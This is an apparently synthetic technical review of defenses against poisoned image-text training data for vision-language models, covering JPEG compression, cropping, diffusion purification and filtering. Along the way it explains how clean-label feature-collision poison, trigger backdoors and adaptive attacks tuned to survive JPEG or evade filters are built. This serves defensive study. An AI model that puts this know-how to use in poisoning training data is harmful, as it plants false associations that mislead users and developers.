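# Image purification, data filtering and robust fine-tuning against poisoned vision-language training data

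## How poisoned image-text examples change a model, and where a defense can act

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can describe a photograph, read a chart or explain a warning light on a dashboard. Developers usually build one by joining a network trained on images to a network trained on text. They then adapt the pair to a task by training it on examples that each contain an image, a question or instruction, and the desired answer. This step is called visual instruction tuning.

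Training examples often come from people the developer does not know, such as website owners, contractors, customers, and the compilers of public datasets. Someone who contributes even a small share of the examples can change the model's output for chosen images while barely changing its ordinary test scores. This is called data poisoning, and the poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied or altered. Defenders have tried transforming the training images to destroy anything the attacker hid in them (purification), removing suspicious examples (filtering), and fine-tuning in ways that limit the poison's effect (robust fine-tuning). Which of these defenses can work depends on where in the model the poison acts.

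### From image to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the training method of the same name and LLaVA, the model whose layout many later experiments use. A vision encoder first turns an image X into feature vectors Z = g(X). LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings, so similar contents should have nearby embeddings. A connector then converts the features into the format of the language model's word vectors. In the first LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix W, so H = W·Z. The language model processes H like extra words beside the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

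*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and uses a higher-resolution CLIP encoder. Many of the defense tests use LLaVA-1.5 as the model under attack.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images, then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. The encoder stayed fixed throughout. In both stages, they computed the loss, the quantity that training reduces, only on the answer tokens. Each training step therefore makes the answer more probable for the given image features and question, and an attacker uses poisoned examples to create this kind of association.

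Large developers train more of the model than this. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then updated the whole model, including the encoder, on about a trillion more. The general recipe described in the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) follows a similar order, and all parameters can change during instruction tuning.

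People who adapt a finished model with a few thousand examples tend to freeze the encoder. *Read Before You Use* (2026) adapts two Qwen3-VL models with 6,722 question-answer instances and freezes both the encoder and the connector. It trains the language model with LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a small correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to train. Together AI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide describes a similar default for its commercial service, where jobs update only the language model's parameters. Customers can also train the encoder, but the guide says they rarely need to.

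A typical small fine-tuning job uses a public encoder and leaves it unchanged, so an attacker can download the same file and compute exactly which features any image will produce. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists this reuse of pretrained parts as one reason poisoning is a larger risk for models that take images.

### Fine-tuning as a service

This research usually assumes a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. Google Cloud's *Image tuning* guide describes such a service for Gemini models, and Fireworks AI accepts vision datasets of up to 3 million examples, too many to inspect by hand. The customer may be the attacker, or may have collected the examples in good faith from a source an attacker had tampered with. In the second case, both the customer and the provider want the poisoned examples removed.

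Providers check uploads mostly for prohibited content, not for poisoning. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide describes a scan that excludes images with people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, followed by a test of the finished model in 13 safety categories such as hate and violence. The ban on faces would incidentally stop an attack that uses photographs of politicians. Images of dashboard lights with subtly altered pixels break none of these rules, and misreading a dashboard light does not fall under the safety categories. OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to organizations that had not used it before on May 7, 2026, and will take no new jobs from existing customers from January 6, 2027.

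### Triggered examples and clean-label examples

The simpler kind of poison pairs a visible mark, called the trigger, with a false answer. In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) write the training set as N examples (x, q, y) of image, question and answer. The attacker picks a fraction r of them, adds the trigger to each image, and replaces every correct answer with the same false answer y†. In the paper's standard test, r was 10%, the trigger was a small black square at the center of the image, and the false answer was "Backdoor Attack!".

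They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on a set of school science questions poisoned in this way. The model then answered 91.72% of ordinary test questions correctly and gave the attacker's string for 97.32% of images with the square. A hidden behavior that appears only with a trigger, here the square, is called a backdoor. Ordinary tests miss it because their images don't contain the trigger. The poisoned training examples are easier to spot, since anyone who opened one would see a science question with an absurd answer.

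Clean-label poison removes that clue. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, wanted a model to describe images of one concept as though they showed another, for instance to call a check-engine light a low-fuel light. Every poisoned example in their attack shows a real low-fuel light, with a text that correctly describes a low-fuel light. The attacker has changed only the pixels, by amounts too small to notice. To choose the changes, the attacker solves

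minimize ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ over x_p, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here F is the vision encoder, x_d is the clean picture of the fuel light, x_o is a picture of the engine light (the concept under attack), and x_p is the poisoned picture. The first expression is the distance between the encoder features of x_p and x_o. The constraint limits how much any pixel value in x_p may differ from the clean picture. Xu and colleagues set ε to 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The result is a feature collision, in which a person looking at x_p sees a fuel light but the encoder produces nearly the same vectors as it would for an engine light.

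During fine-tuning, the language model receives the poisoned image only as features F(x_p), passed through the connector, together with a text about low fuel. Training makes that text more probable for those features. Since F(x_p) is close to F(x_o), the weights change almost as they would if someone had labeled a picture of an engine light "low fuel". When a user later uploads an unaltered photograph of an engine light, its features are also close to F(x_p), so the model answers "low fuel" without needing a trigger. Freezing the encoder helps the attacker because a collision computed in advance still holds at the end of training.

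*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced feature collision for image classifiers and reported that it was extremely powerful in transfer learning, where a developer builds on a network that someone else has trained. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) explains that the attack may be less effective against a different feature extractor, because two images that nearly coincide for one extractor may lie far apart for another. Xu and colleagues tested this by computing their poison on two vision-language models and then training a third, LLaVA-1.5, on it. The attack was weaker but generally still worked.

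Adding 30 poisoned examples to 3,500 clean image-text pairs was enough for an attack success rate above 60%. With 50, the rate was above 80% for the dashboard light and above 95% for a second task, in which the attack aimed to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Scores on two standard question-answering benchmarks were about the same as those of a model trained on clean data.

Other clean-label attacks don't use feature collisions. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) poisons preference data, in which each example holds a better and a worse answer to the same question about an image. The attack leaves all text and rankings correct but changes pixels so that the training gradient of a poisoned example (the direction in which it pushes the model's weights) points toward the attacker's answer. It reached success rates of up to 98% with 2% of the data poisoned. A defense that works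 by undoing feature collisions may not stop this attack. Backdoor examples can also combine a trigger with a clean label, meaning text that matches the picture.

### Where a defender can step in

The first place a defense can act is the image itself. A defender can compress every training picture, crop it, or pass it through an image generator that removes noise, and then train as usual. This requires no clean reference data, no access to the model's internals, and no knowledge of which examples are poisoned. However, clean pictures also lose some detail, and the text stays unchanged. If the black square disappears but "Backdoor Attack!" remains as the answer, the example is still wrong, though it no longer ties the false answer to a trigger.

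Filtering requires more information, and how much varies widely. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters the data before training, using public image and text encoders and no access to the model that will be trained. It searches for examples whose neighbors by image differ from their neighbors by text, and for phrases that recur suspiciously often. Rong and colleagues instead fine-tune the model on the suspect data first, measure how narrowly its attention concentrates on parts of each image, discard the suspicious examples, and fine-tune again. Their method needs no clean data, but it needs the attention maps and a second training run, which are available to a provider but generally not to a customer who can reach the model only through a web interface.

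A defender can also change the training procedure to limit the effect of poison that gets through, either by updating fewer weights or by penalizing the kind of change that poison causes. A defender who controls the training run can do this without having to identify any poisoned examples. A related repair is to continue training on examples known to be clean, which a customer with unvetted data may not have.

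The last option is to examine the finished model, either before release or as each query arrives. This requires access to the weights or internal activations, and usually some idea of what to look for. If the model has a backdoor, the inspector can search for its trigger. Clean-label poisoning leaves no trigger to find, only a wrong association for one of the many thousands of concepts a model can name. If the inspection finds a problem, the developer still has to repair the model.

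### Counting what a filter catches

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either is low.

Take 10,000 training examples and a filter with 95% recall and 95% precision, first with 10% of the examples poisoned and then with 1%.

| | 10% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
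|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 1,000 | 100 |
| Clean examples | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Poisoned examples removed | 950 | 95 |
| Poisoned examples remaining | 50 | 5 |
| Clean examples lost | 50 | 5 |
| Poison rate after filtering | 0.56% | 0.05% |

The second column looks better in every respect, and it describes a far more accurate filter. That filter wrongly discards only 5 of 9,900 clean examples, or about one in 2,000, compared with one in 180 in the first column. A real filter's error rate on clean data does not fall just because the attacker adds less poison. At one error in 180, the filter would discard 55 clean examples along with the 95 poisoned ones, and precision would drop from 95% to 63%. Precision measured at a 10% poison rate is therefore a poor guide to precision at 1%.

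Li and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the share of clean data lost. Averaged over 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. Applied to the count above, those averages would mean losing about 480 clean examples at the 10% poison rate and about 530 at the 1% rate, where precision would be only 16%. That precision figure assumes recall stays as high when poison is scarce, but when Li and colleagues varied the poison rate, their filter missed the poison at all four nonzero rates below 5%. On data with no poison, it still removed 5–10% of single-source collections and 20% of a mixed one.

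Fifty remaining poisoned examples may still be enough for an attack to succeed. They were enough in Shadowcast, although they were mixed with 3,500 clean examples rather than 9,000. For text-only language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples left behind matters as well as the percentage. High recall also doesn't guarantee a weaker attack. In one attack that Li and colleagues tested on a CLIP model, their filter removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control run, removing only the detected examples left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poisoned examples reduced it to 1.55%.

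A defense therefore has to be judged by the model it produces. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which that model gives the attacker's answer. Clean performance is the model's score on ordinary inputs, such as accuracy on questions or a similarity score for captions, and the drop in that score shows how much the defense harms ordinary use. The success rate has to be compared with that of a model trained without poison, which may already give the attacker's answer. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the attacker wanted the model to describe video games as good for physical health, and LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already did so for about half of the test images. Some attacks also barely work even without a defense. One of the 19 attacks in the TraceGuard tests succeeded only 0.02% of the time before any defense, so a filter had almost nothing to reduce.

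### Attackers who know the defense

Most published results test a defense against attacks designed before it existed, but a real attacker can read the paper and build an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defense. Most defenses respond to a side effect of the poison, such as fragile pixels, odd neighbors or narrow attention. If the attacker can remove the side effect and keep the false association, the defense's good results no longer apply.

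Attackers can sometimes adapt to a defense easily. Xu and colleagues approximated JPEG compression when computing their poison, and in most cases the attack then succeeded more often against compressed training images. Rong and colleagues scattered several small patches over each image instead of using one, to spread the model's attention. Their filter's F1 fell from 96.71 to 83.40, but the backdoor still almost never worked after filtering.

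Evading a filter can also weaken the attack. Li and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard and let it modify both images and wording. For the BadCLIP++ backdoor, recall fell to 1%, but the modified attack succeeded only 8% of the time with no defense in place, down from 87%, so the low recall doesn't show that the filter was useless. The attacker did better with the Text-Guided Backdoor. Spreading the target over two alternative phrasings cut recall to 12.67% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%.

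## JPEG compression and cropping against Shadowcast

The easiest way to disturb a hidden pixel pattern is to process training images as many developers already do, by saving them as JPEGs or randomly cropping and rescaling them. Xu and colleagues tried both against Shadowcast, their clean-label attack, in a paper first posted in February 2024. If either treatment erased the pattern, it would fully repair the poisoned example, because the text is already true. Once the encoder again represents the fuel light as a fuel light, the example is ordinary training data.

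### The attack under test

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA and kept the vision encoder frozen. They mixed between 5 and 200 poisoned examples into the 3,500 clean pairs and made one pass through the data in batches of 128, for about 28 weight updates in total. Each poisoned example contributed to only one update.

The attacker wanted a wrong label in two of the attack's four tasks and a misleading description in the other two, which Xu and colleagues call persuasion attacks.

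| Picture the user uploads | Answer the attacker wants | Pictures in the poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Joe Biden |
| Check-engine light | Low-fuel light | Low-fuel lights |
| Hamburger and fries | Healthy, nutritious food | Healthy meals |
| Children playing video games | An activity good for physical health | Children playing sports |

They tested each task on 200 pictures not used to make the poison. A label attack succeeded if the answer mentioned the false label and left out the true one. For the persuasion tasks, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether the answer agreed with the attacker's description, and human raters gave the same verdict 99% of the time on 270 answers per task.

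With no defense, 50 poisoned examples (1.4% of the size of the clean set) were enough for both label attacks to succeed more than 80% of the time. On another model, MiniGPT-v2, 50 examples gave success rates above 50%.

### What JPEG does to a small pixel change

ITU's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1993) defines the JPEG image format, and ISO/IEC (1993) published it as an identical international standard. JPEG software usually separates brightness from color first, and often stores the color at lower resolution. It then divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.

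A cosine transform rewrites every block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns. They run from a flat gray, through broad waves, to a fine texture that changes from one pixel to the next. For pixel values s(x, y), with x and y running from 0 to 7, the amount of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

S(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ s(x, y) · cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16],

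where C(0) = 1/√2 and C is 1 for every other frequency. S(u, v) is called a coefficient. Apart from small numerical errors, the transform loses nothing, and the 64 coefficients are enough to rebuild the block.

The loss comes from rounding. The software divides each coefficient by a number Q from a quantization table, which has one entry per pattern, and stores the nearest integer. A program that opens the file multiplies the integer by Q again, so the coefficient it recovers is

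S′ = Q · round(S/Q).

A large step Q rounds coefficients coarsely and turns any smaller than half of Q into zero. ISO/IEC's example table for brightness comes from experiments on human vision. It uses small steps for broad patterns and mostly large ones for fine patterns, where people notice errors less. This makes JPEG look promising as a defense, because an attacker also wants changes that people won't notice.

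The "quality" setting in most software scales this table. In Debian's *jcparam.c*, from the widely used libjpeg library, quality 50 leaves the table unchanged. Above 50, the code multiplies every entry by (200 − 2 × quality) percent, so quality 75 halves them.

Suppose the attacker changes one block by adding a single pattern with a peak of 8 gray levels, the most Shadowcast allows, and that the original block's coefficient for that pattern is zero. The largest product of the two cosines is 0.962 for both the finest pattern (u = v = 7) and a broad one (u = v = 1), so the new coefficient in either case is 4 × 8 / 0.962, or about 33.3.

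| Pattern | Quality | Step Q | 33.3 / Q | Stored integer | Recovered coefficient | Recovered peak, in gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest | 50 | 99 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finest | 75 | 50 | 0.67 | 1 | 50 | 12.0 |
| Broad | 50 | 12 | 2.77 | 3 | 36 | 8.7 |
| Broad | 75 | 6 | 5.54 | 6 | 36 | 8.7 |

(Half of 99 is 49.5, which the scaling rule in Skia, Google's graphics library, rounds to 50.)

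JPEG compression at quality 50 removes the fine pattern but barely changes the broad one. At quality 75, both patterns survive, and the fine one comes out 50% stronger. No single pattern at full strength would disappear at quality 75, because the largest step in the brightness table falls from 121 at quality 50 to 61, and 33.3/61 still rounds to 1. Much lower quality doesn't necessarily remove the broad pattern either. At quality 10, the steps are five times as large as at quality 50, so the broad pattern's step is 60, and 33.3/60 also rounds to 1.

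Real perturbations mix many patterns, which helps the defender. The cosine transform preserves the sum of squares, so if all 64 pixels change by 8 gray levels, the squares of the coefficients add up to 64 × 8² = 4,096. If that total is spread evenly, each coefficient has a size of only 8. At quality 50, a coefficient of 8 is sure to survive only where the quantization step is below 16, which is true of 8 of the 64 table entries, all for broad patterns. At quality 75, it is true of 21 entries.

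The assumption that the picture contains none of the pattern also matters. In a textured area, the finest pattern might already have a coefficient of 40, which rounds to 0 when divided by 99. The attack raises the coefficient to 73.3, which rounds to 1 and is recovered as 99, so compression turns a change of 33 into a change of 99. If the original coefficients are spread evenly between the rounding points, this happens about one time in three, so the perturbation keeps its full strength when averaged over many blocks but becomes noisier. JPEG should therefore remove fine perturbations best from smooth areas, such as a clear sky or a plain dashboard.

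This arithmetic doesn't give the strength of the surviving attack, because that depends on how the vision encoder responds to the remaining perturbation. Measuring it requires a training run.

### Compressed and cropped training data

Xu and colleagues JPEG-compressed all training examples, clean and poisoned, and then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on them. The attack stayed effective in three of the four tasks. They do not name the fourth task in their discussion, and they plot the success rates without giving the values. They also don't state the JPEG quality, which is a serious gap because quality 50 and quality 75 can have opposite effects on the same perturbation. A developer therefore cannot tell whether stronger compression would have stopped the attack, or whether the compression was already so strong that there was little room to increase it.

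Cropping did worse as a defense. Earlier research on image classifiers had found that random changes to training pictures weaken poisoning, so Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 with random resizing and cropping, a routine step in training some other vision-language models. The attack remained effective in all four tasks, even though they had made the poison without accounting for these changes. This is probably because the perturbation covers the whole picture. A crop that keeps enough of an object, such as a fuel light, to be useful for training also keeps the altered pixels on and around it. Resizing blends neighboring pixels, which blurs fine patterns but does little to broad ones.

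Xu and colleagues set no threshold for calling the attack "effective." If compression had cut the success rate on the politicians from 95% to 60%, the attack would still be effective in the ordinary sense, yet the defense would have prevented more than a third of the false answers. On the video-game task, a 60% rate would show a much smaller effect from the attack, because the clean model already gave the attacker's answer about half the time.

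A defense can also help by raising the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Making the extra examples would not take much computing. One poisoned image took 86 seconds on average, so 50 take a little over an hour and 100 take under two and a half hours. Getting twice as many examples into someone else's dataset may be harder, and it gives a filter more to find.

It is unknown how much compression or cropping lowers ordinary accuracy, because Xu and colleagues report benchmark scores only for models trained without any defense. Those models, both poisoned and clean, scored about 56 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and about 59 on GQA, which tests questions about objects and how they relate. Mild compression probably lowers accuracy little on photographs, since ISO/IEC notes that halving the example table, as quality 75 does, usually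 gives a picture nearly indistinguishable from the source. It may do more harm to small print in scanned documents and charts, which neither benchmark concentrates on. In visual instruction tuning, cropping can also remove the object that the question or description is about, and the model then learns from that example to describe something that isn't in the picture.

The two defense experiments cover only LLaVA-1.5. They also favor the attacker, because they leave out poison made with a different model's encoder, which was weaker even without a defense. Compression might do more against such poison, which would matter to a developer who keeps the encoder private, but Xu and colleagues do not report testing this.

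### An attacker who plans for compression

To make a poisoned picture, the attacker's program repeatedly calculates how the encoder's features would shift if a pixel changed slightly. With JPEG rounding, a slight change to a pixel usually leaves every stored integer the same, so the calculation gives no direction for improvement. Xu and colleagues used a published approximation of JPEG that replaces the rounding with a smooth function. This let them adjust the pixels to produce the wanted features after compression rather than before it.

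Xu and colleagues report higher success rates against compressed training data on all four tasks, including the one where ordinary compression had worked as a defense. The worked example suggests that this is possible because the limit of 8 gray levels applies to pixels and not to frequencies, so the attacker can move the change from patterns that rounding erases to patterns that it keeps. Planning for random crops helped the attacker in the same way. The paper again shows the size of the gain only in plotted curves. It also doesn't specify whether the approximation used the same quality setting as the defender, so it is unclear how much the attacker has to know.

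Choosing the JPEG quality at random or setting it very low may not be enough, judging by tests on altered pictures that users send to a finished model. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defenses against a collection of attack images, including some optimized to survive JPEG at quality 75 and others hardened against qualities down to 10. It scores each defense, page by page, on whichever attack image does best against it, which is a much stricter rule than reporting how one fixed attack fares. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) also found that its strongest attack on finished models remained effective at quality 75. These results don't carry over directly to poison, which has to change the model's weights, while an attack on a finished model only has to mislead it about one picture. They do show that a perturbation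 can keep influencing a vision encoder after compression, which poison also needs. The same seems to hold in fine-tuning, where *DP^2-VL* (2026) found that JPEG left part of the protection in place on photographs altered to protect people's privacy.

JPEG compression may be more useful in combination with another defense. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) studies poisons that target textual inversion, a method for teaching an image generator a new concept from a few pictures. Compressing the pictures first generally improved two existing defenses, Regeneration and Adverse-Cleaner, but made a third, PDMPure, worse, so a developer would have to test the combination.

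### How much the pixels matter

Xu and colleagues treated compression and cropping as realistic conditions that the attack had to survive. They did not explore dedicated defenses, but named filtering and adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs) as candidates for future work. They expected difficulties with both because existing versions were designed for image classifiers, which have different architectures and loss functions. These methods also need a lot of memory and computing when a model has billions of parameters, and many noticeably reduce accuracy.

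*Memory Makes The Poison* (Ho, Epa and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt about any defense that cleans images. It attributes the success of such attacks less to the hidden perturbation than to vision-language models' tendency to over-memorize concepts from fine-tuning and repeat them where they don't belong. Furong Huang co-wrote both this paper and Shadowcast.

Applied to the politicians, this argument would mean that the false answer could remain even after JPEG removed every trace of the perturbation. The clean data consists of general picture descriptions, and the attacker adds 50 texts that all name Joe Biden, often in a suit and at a podium. A model that learns to connect men in suits with that name may call Donald Trump "Joe Biden" even if nobody has altered a pixel. Ho and colleagues describe the best purification methods as ineffective so far. They propose RejectShield,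 a defense that uses rejection to disrupt the memorization, and report that it cut attack success by up to 99% across eight settings while largely preserving normal performance.

Some of the Shadowcast results are hard to explain by memorization alone. Adjusting the pixels to survive compression raised the success rate on compressed data, and computing them on a different model generally lowered it. Both changes affect the pictures but not the aim of the texts, so the pixels must contribute something, though it is harder to say how much. Xu and colleagues compared their poisoned models with one trained on the 3,500 ordinary pairs alone, without the extra texts about Joe Biden. They did not compare them with a model trained on the same 50 texts with unaltered photographs. If that model also called Trump "Joe Biden" most of the time, no JPEG setting could lower the success rate much.

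## Diffusion denoising of perturbed and triggered images

JPEG compression follows a published rule, so an attacker can put a perturbation in patterns that compression preserves. Cleaning images with a diffusion model is less predictable. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time, which teaches it what ordinary pictures look like. A defender can add some noise to a training image and have the model remove it. The model should restore the visible scene but not the hidden perturbation, because ordinary pictures don't contain one.

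### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed this method and called it DiffPure. They wanted to protect image classifiers from altered test pictures, but a defender can treat training pictures in the same way. The defender chooses a time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise) and computes

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε.

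Here x_a is the suspect image, ε is Gaussian noise drawn separately for every pixel value, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* grows. The diffusion model then goes from t* back to 0 in small steps. Each step makes the image more probable and adds a little new noise.

Suppose α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The formula shrinks the picture to 95% of its contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 40 gray levels. That is five times the size of a perturbation of 8 gray levels. The outline of a car survives because noise averages out over many pixels. Averaging a block of 10 × 10 pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 4 gray levels. The denoiser can recover large or high-contrast shapes, but it can't separate a faint, fine pattern from the noise it learned to remove. A faint perturbation is more likely to survive if it shifts a broad area of pixels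 in the same direction, because averaging doesn't cancel it.

Nie and colleagues proved two results about the choice of t*. As the noise increases, altered pictures and clean pictures become statistically harder to tell apart, so more noise always hides the perturbation better. The other result limits how far the purified picture x̂ can be from the clean original x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s,

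where ε_a is the perturbation, γ grows with t*, and C_δ and C_s are constants. The last two terms are the possible damage from adding noise and restoring the picture. This limit is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so it doesn't prove that purification brings a picture closer to the original. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

On CIFAR-10, raising the noise level t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased accuracy under one attack from 77.43% to 81.40% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.03% to 89.02%. Adding still more noise eventually lowers accuracy under attack too, because it removes the image's content along with the perturbation, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) also notes.

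The right amount of noise depends on what the model has to recognize. Nie and colleagues could raise t* to 0.5 for a classifier that detects eyeglasses in portraits and keep about 94% accuracy on clean images. Eyeglasses are a large feature, but small print or the exact shape of a face would probably not survive that much noise. A vision-language model may have to learn all of these from the same dataset.

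Nie and colleagues note that purification is too slow for real-time use and can't undo changes to an image's colors. Speed matters less for training data, which a developer has to clean only once.

### Faces in protected photographs

*DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested DiffPure in visual instruction tuning, but as a tool for invading privacy. In its scenario, an intruder collects a person's photographs from social media, writes descriptions that include the person's name, and fine-tunes a vision-language model on them. Anyone can then upload another photograph of that person and learn who it shows. To prevent this, people perturb their pictures before posting them, and the intruder tries to remove the perturbation with DiffPure. Success would be encouraging for a developer with poisoned data, who also needs to undo a pixel change that misleads the vision encoder.

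The setting resembles Shadowcast. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA and limited the perturbation to 8/255. They computed each perturbation to move the picture's features, measured after the connector, toward the exact opposite of the original features. What the model learns from such pictures should then not carry over to ordinary photographs of the same person. While computing the perturbations, they applied random blur, Gaussian noise, resizing, cropping and small covered areas so that the protection would survive these changes. They did not include JPEG compression or diffusion.

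Their simplest test covers ten people and 250 photographs, split between training and testing. The results below are for general requests such as "Describe this image in detail." The last column shows how much of the learning blocked by the protection returned, calculated as (rate − 2.14) / (94.00 − 2.14).

| Training photographs | Correct identifications | Blocked learning recovered |
|---|---|---|
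| Unprotected | 94.00% | – |
| Protected | 2.14% | 0% |
| Protected, then JPEG quality 75 | 16.50% | 16% |
| Protected, then JPEG quality 50 | 24.40% | 24% |
| Protected, then DiffPure, 250 steps | 22.30% | 22% |
| Protected, then DiffPure, 100 steps | 28.15% | 28% |
| Protected, then 5 × 5 blur | 32.40% | 33% |

Miao and colleagues write that stronger purification "substantially reduces the induced feature shift" and partly restores the intruder's ability to learn. "Partly" is accurate, but "substantially" suggests a stronger result than DiffPure achieved. It recovered at most 28% of the blocked learning, and direct questions about the person gave almost the same figure.

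DiffPure's lead over JPEG is also small. The gap between 28.15% and 24.40% would be fewer than ten photographs even if all 250 had been used for testing. With 100 steps, DiffPure did beat JPEG at quality 50 in all seven of the paper's scenarios, which also cover families, couples, colleagues and people's belongings. But with 250 steps and general requests, it did worse than JPEG at quality 50 at identifying people in all seven.

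Plain blur produced the highest rate in the table, although the perturbations had been prepared for blur. But Miao and colleagues noticed that after heavy blur the model tended to repeat what it had memorized in fine-tuning, regardless of the picture. A repeated name can count as a correct identification even if the model has not recognized anyone. If the same thing happened after DiffPure, the true recovery rate was below 28%.

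More denoising may have done worse because it also changed the faces, which is roughly Miao and colleagues' explanation. They did not train on unprotected photographs purified with DiffPure, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from surviving perturbations and how much from damaged faces. Clean photographs helped the intruder far more than purified ones. When 20% of the training photographs were unprotected and none were purified, the model identified 50.69% of people.

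DiffPure might work better against Shadowcast than it does for the intruder, who needs purified features close enough to the originals for a name learned from them to carry over to new photographs. A developer facing Shadowcast only needs the features of a poisoned fuel light image to stop resembling those of an engine light, and moving them halfway back toward the original might be enough. Shadowcast's standard perturbations were also not designed to withstand blur or noise.

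### Patches and blended pictures

A visible trigger is harder for a denoiser to remove because it is part of the scene. The black square used by Rong and colleagues has sides one-sixteenth as long as the image's shorter side, so it covers 441 pixels in a 336 × 336 image. With α at 0.9, the noise averaged over the square is about 2 gray levels, while the square may be 100 levels darker than its surroundings, so a denoiser that works properly will restore it.

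*SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced a purification method that adds weak noise to the whole picture to destroy faint triggers, then stronger noise to places that seem to contain a visible one. According to *SemPurify* (2026), the method finds these places by measuring structural similarity and needs some clean data to set its thresholds. Another method, zero-shot image purification (ZIP), first damages the picture by removing its color and blurring it, according to *BDFirewall* (2025). Shi, Du and colleagues explain in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* that this damage alone weakens the attack but also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. A diffusion model then restores the lost content, guided by what remains.

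*Lite-BD* (2026) classifies both as methods that destroy triggers at test time. The fine-tuned model keeps its backdoor, so every image a user sends has to go through the purifier. This avoids the problem of false answers left in the training data, but diffusion slows every query.

Two papers about rival defenses tested these methods on vision-language models. Rong and colleagues compared ZIP with their own attention-based filter. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) compared SampDetox with a filter based on how attention is divided between image and text. Both papers poisoned 10% of the training examples and used "Backdoor Attack!" as the false answer. Clean performance is accuracy, except on Flickr30k, where it is a score for how closely captions match human ones.

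| Defense and model | Trigger | Test data | Attack success, before → after | Clean performance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SampDetox, InternVL2.5 | Blended picture | ScienceQA (school science) | 93.60 → 85.47 | 96.88 → 75.31 |
| SampDetox, Qwen3-VL | Blended picture | ScienceQA | 86.17 → 67.13 | 96.58 → 89.44 |
| ZIP, LLaVA-1.5 | Black square | ScienceQA | 97.32 → 66.48 | 91.72 → 79.97 |
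| ZIP, LLaVA-1.5 | Black square | IconQA (diagrams) | 87.85 → 67.97 | 80.51 → 77.60 |
| ZIP, LLaVA-1.5 | Black square | Flickr30k (everyday photographs) | 82.80 → 6.60 | 71.03 → 36.88 |
| ZIP, LLaVA-1.5 | Black square | RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.90 → 5.78 | 72.01 → 62.57 |

A blended trigger is a second picture mixed faintly into the whole image. It contains broad shapes, which weak noise doesn't hide, and it has no single location where SampDetox could apply strong noise. This would explain why SampDetox lowered attack success by only 8 to 20 percentage points across three models and five datasets. The attack still worked at least 67% of the time, and clean performance fell in 14 of the 15 cases.

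Liu, Fang and Cong attribute the loss of clean performance to noise that destroys detail. Another possible cause is the training data. They describe SampDetox only as a pre-processing step, so they may also have cleaned the training images. The training data would then still have paired "Backdoor Attack!" with pictures whose trigger was now weaker, and the model might sometimes have given that answer for ordinary pictures.

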